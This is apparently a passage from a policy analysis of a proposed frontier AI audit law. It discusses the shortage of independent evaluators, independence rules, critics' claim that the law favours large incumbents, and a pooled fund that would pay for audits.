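A shortage of evaluators could hurt smaller developers more than the audit itself. Only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, and fewer can assess a frontier company, so evaluators could raise their fees when a mandate takes effect. Large developers can pay to reserve an evaluator's time months in advance, even if they don't use all of it.

The difference in what companies can pay is greatest if a model needs approval before release. If delay costs a leading developer $67 million a week, as assumed earlier, it would pay up to $201 million to avoid a three-week wait. A rival with a fiftieth of the sales would pay about $4 million. An evaluator that sold its time to the highest bidder would serve the larger company first.

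Rules on independence can worsen the shortage of evaluators. A ban on other business with frontier companies could exclude Accenture, and a ban on close personal ties could exclude some of METR's staff. Each rule might improve the evaluations but leave fewer people to do them. Legislators could reduce this problem by banning the strongest financial conflicts immediately and phasing in other rules as more evaluators qualify.

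Critics worry that a shortage of assessors would make a safety law protect incumbents. Large companies can gain from a costly rule if it costs their competitors more. Amuse on X argues that a company with $5 billion in revenue can absorb delays and keep an assessor on retainer, while a lab of 12 engineers cannot. It also notes that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the FRONTIER Act, and that Vice President JD Vance was uneasy about frontier companies asking for regulation.

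The sponsors' main answer is the tiered structure. Amuse on X acknowledges that small laboratories would not need a licensed IVO. Small laboratories would not need an annual audit either, so the criticism applies mainly to developers that have just crossed a threshold or soon will. The largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until the government had licensed one with room for a client.

The Government Accountability Office's yearly review of the assessor market would also cover evaluators' independence and the barriers to new firms. Amuse on X calls the review "useful and late" because it would not add any evaluators. Amuse on X also calls for qualification standards that new evaluators with different methods can meet, and for any assessor that rejects a developer's model to give written reasons. The standards could help new evaluators enter the market, and the written reasons would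 let courts and rival evaluators check the verdict.

Supporters expect the mandate to increase the supply of assessors. The argument in Fortune is that most safety experts now work for the developers, and that guaranteed demand would draw engineers and auditors into a separate profession. King adds that developers will avoid assessors who are slow, incompetent or expensive, while the government can revoke the licences of those who do biased or shoddy work. Competition may well lower prices once there are enough assessors, but it could also let developers choose a lenient one. This is a serious concern because auditors who competed for clients in Gujarat often reported false readings for them.

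A common fund could address both problems. Suppose developers paid 0.05% of their annual AI spending into it, and the fund chose their auditors and paid the $3 million for each audit. A developer spending $333 million would contribute about $167,000, and one spending $30 billion would contribute $15 million. The largest companies would probably resist subsidising their smaller rivals. The fund could also stop them from outbidding those rivals for an evaluator, though it would still have to decide whose audit came first.
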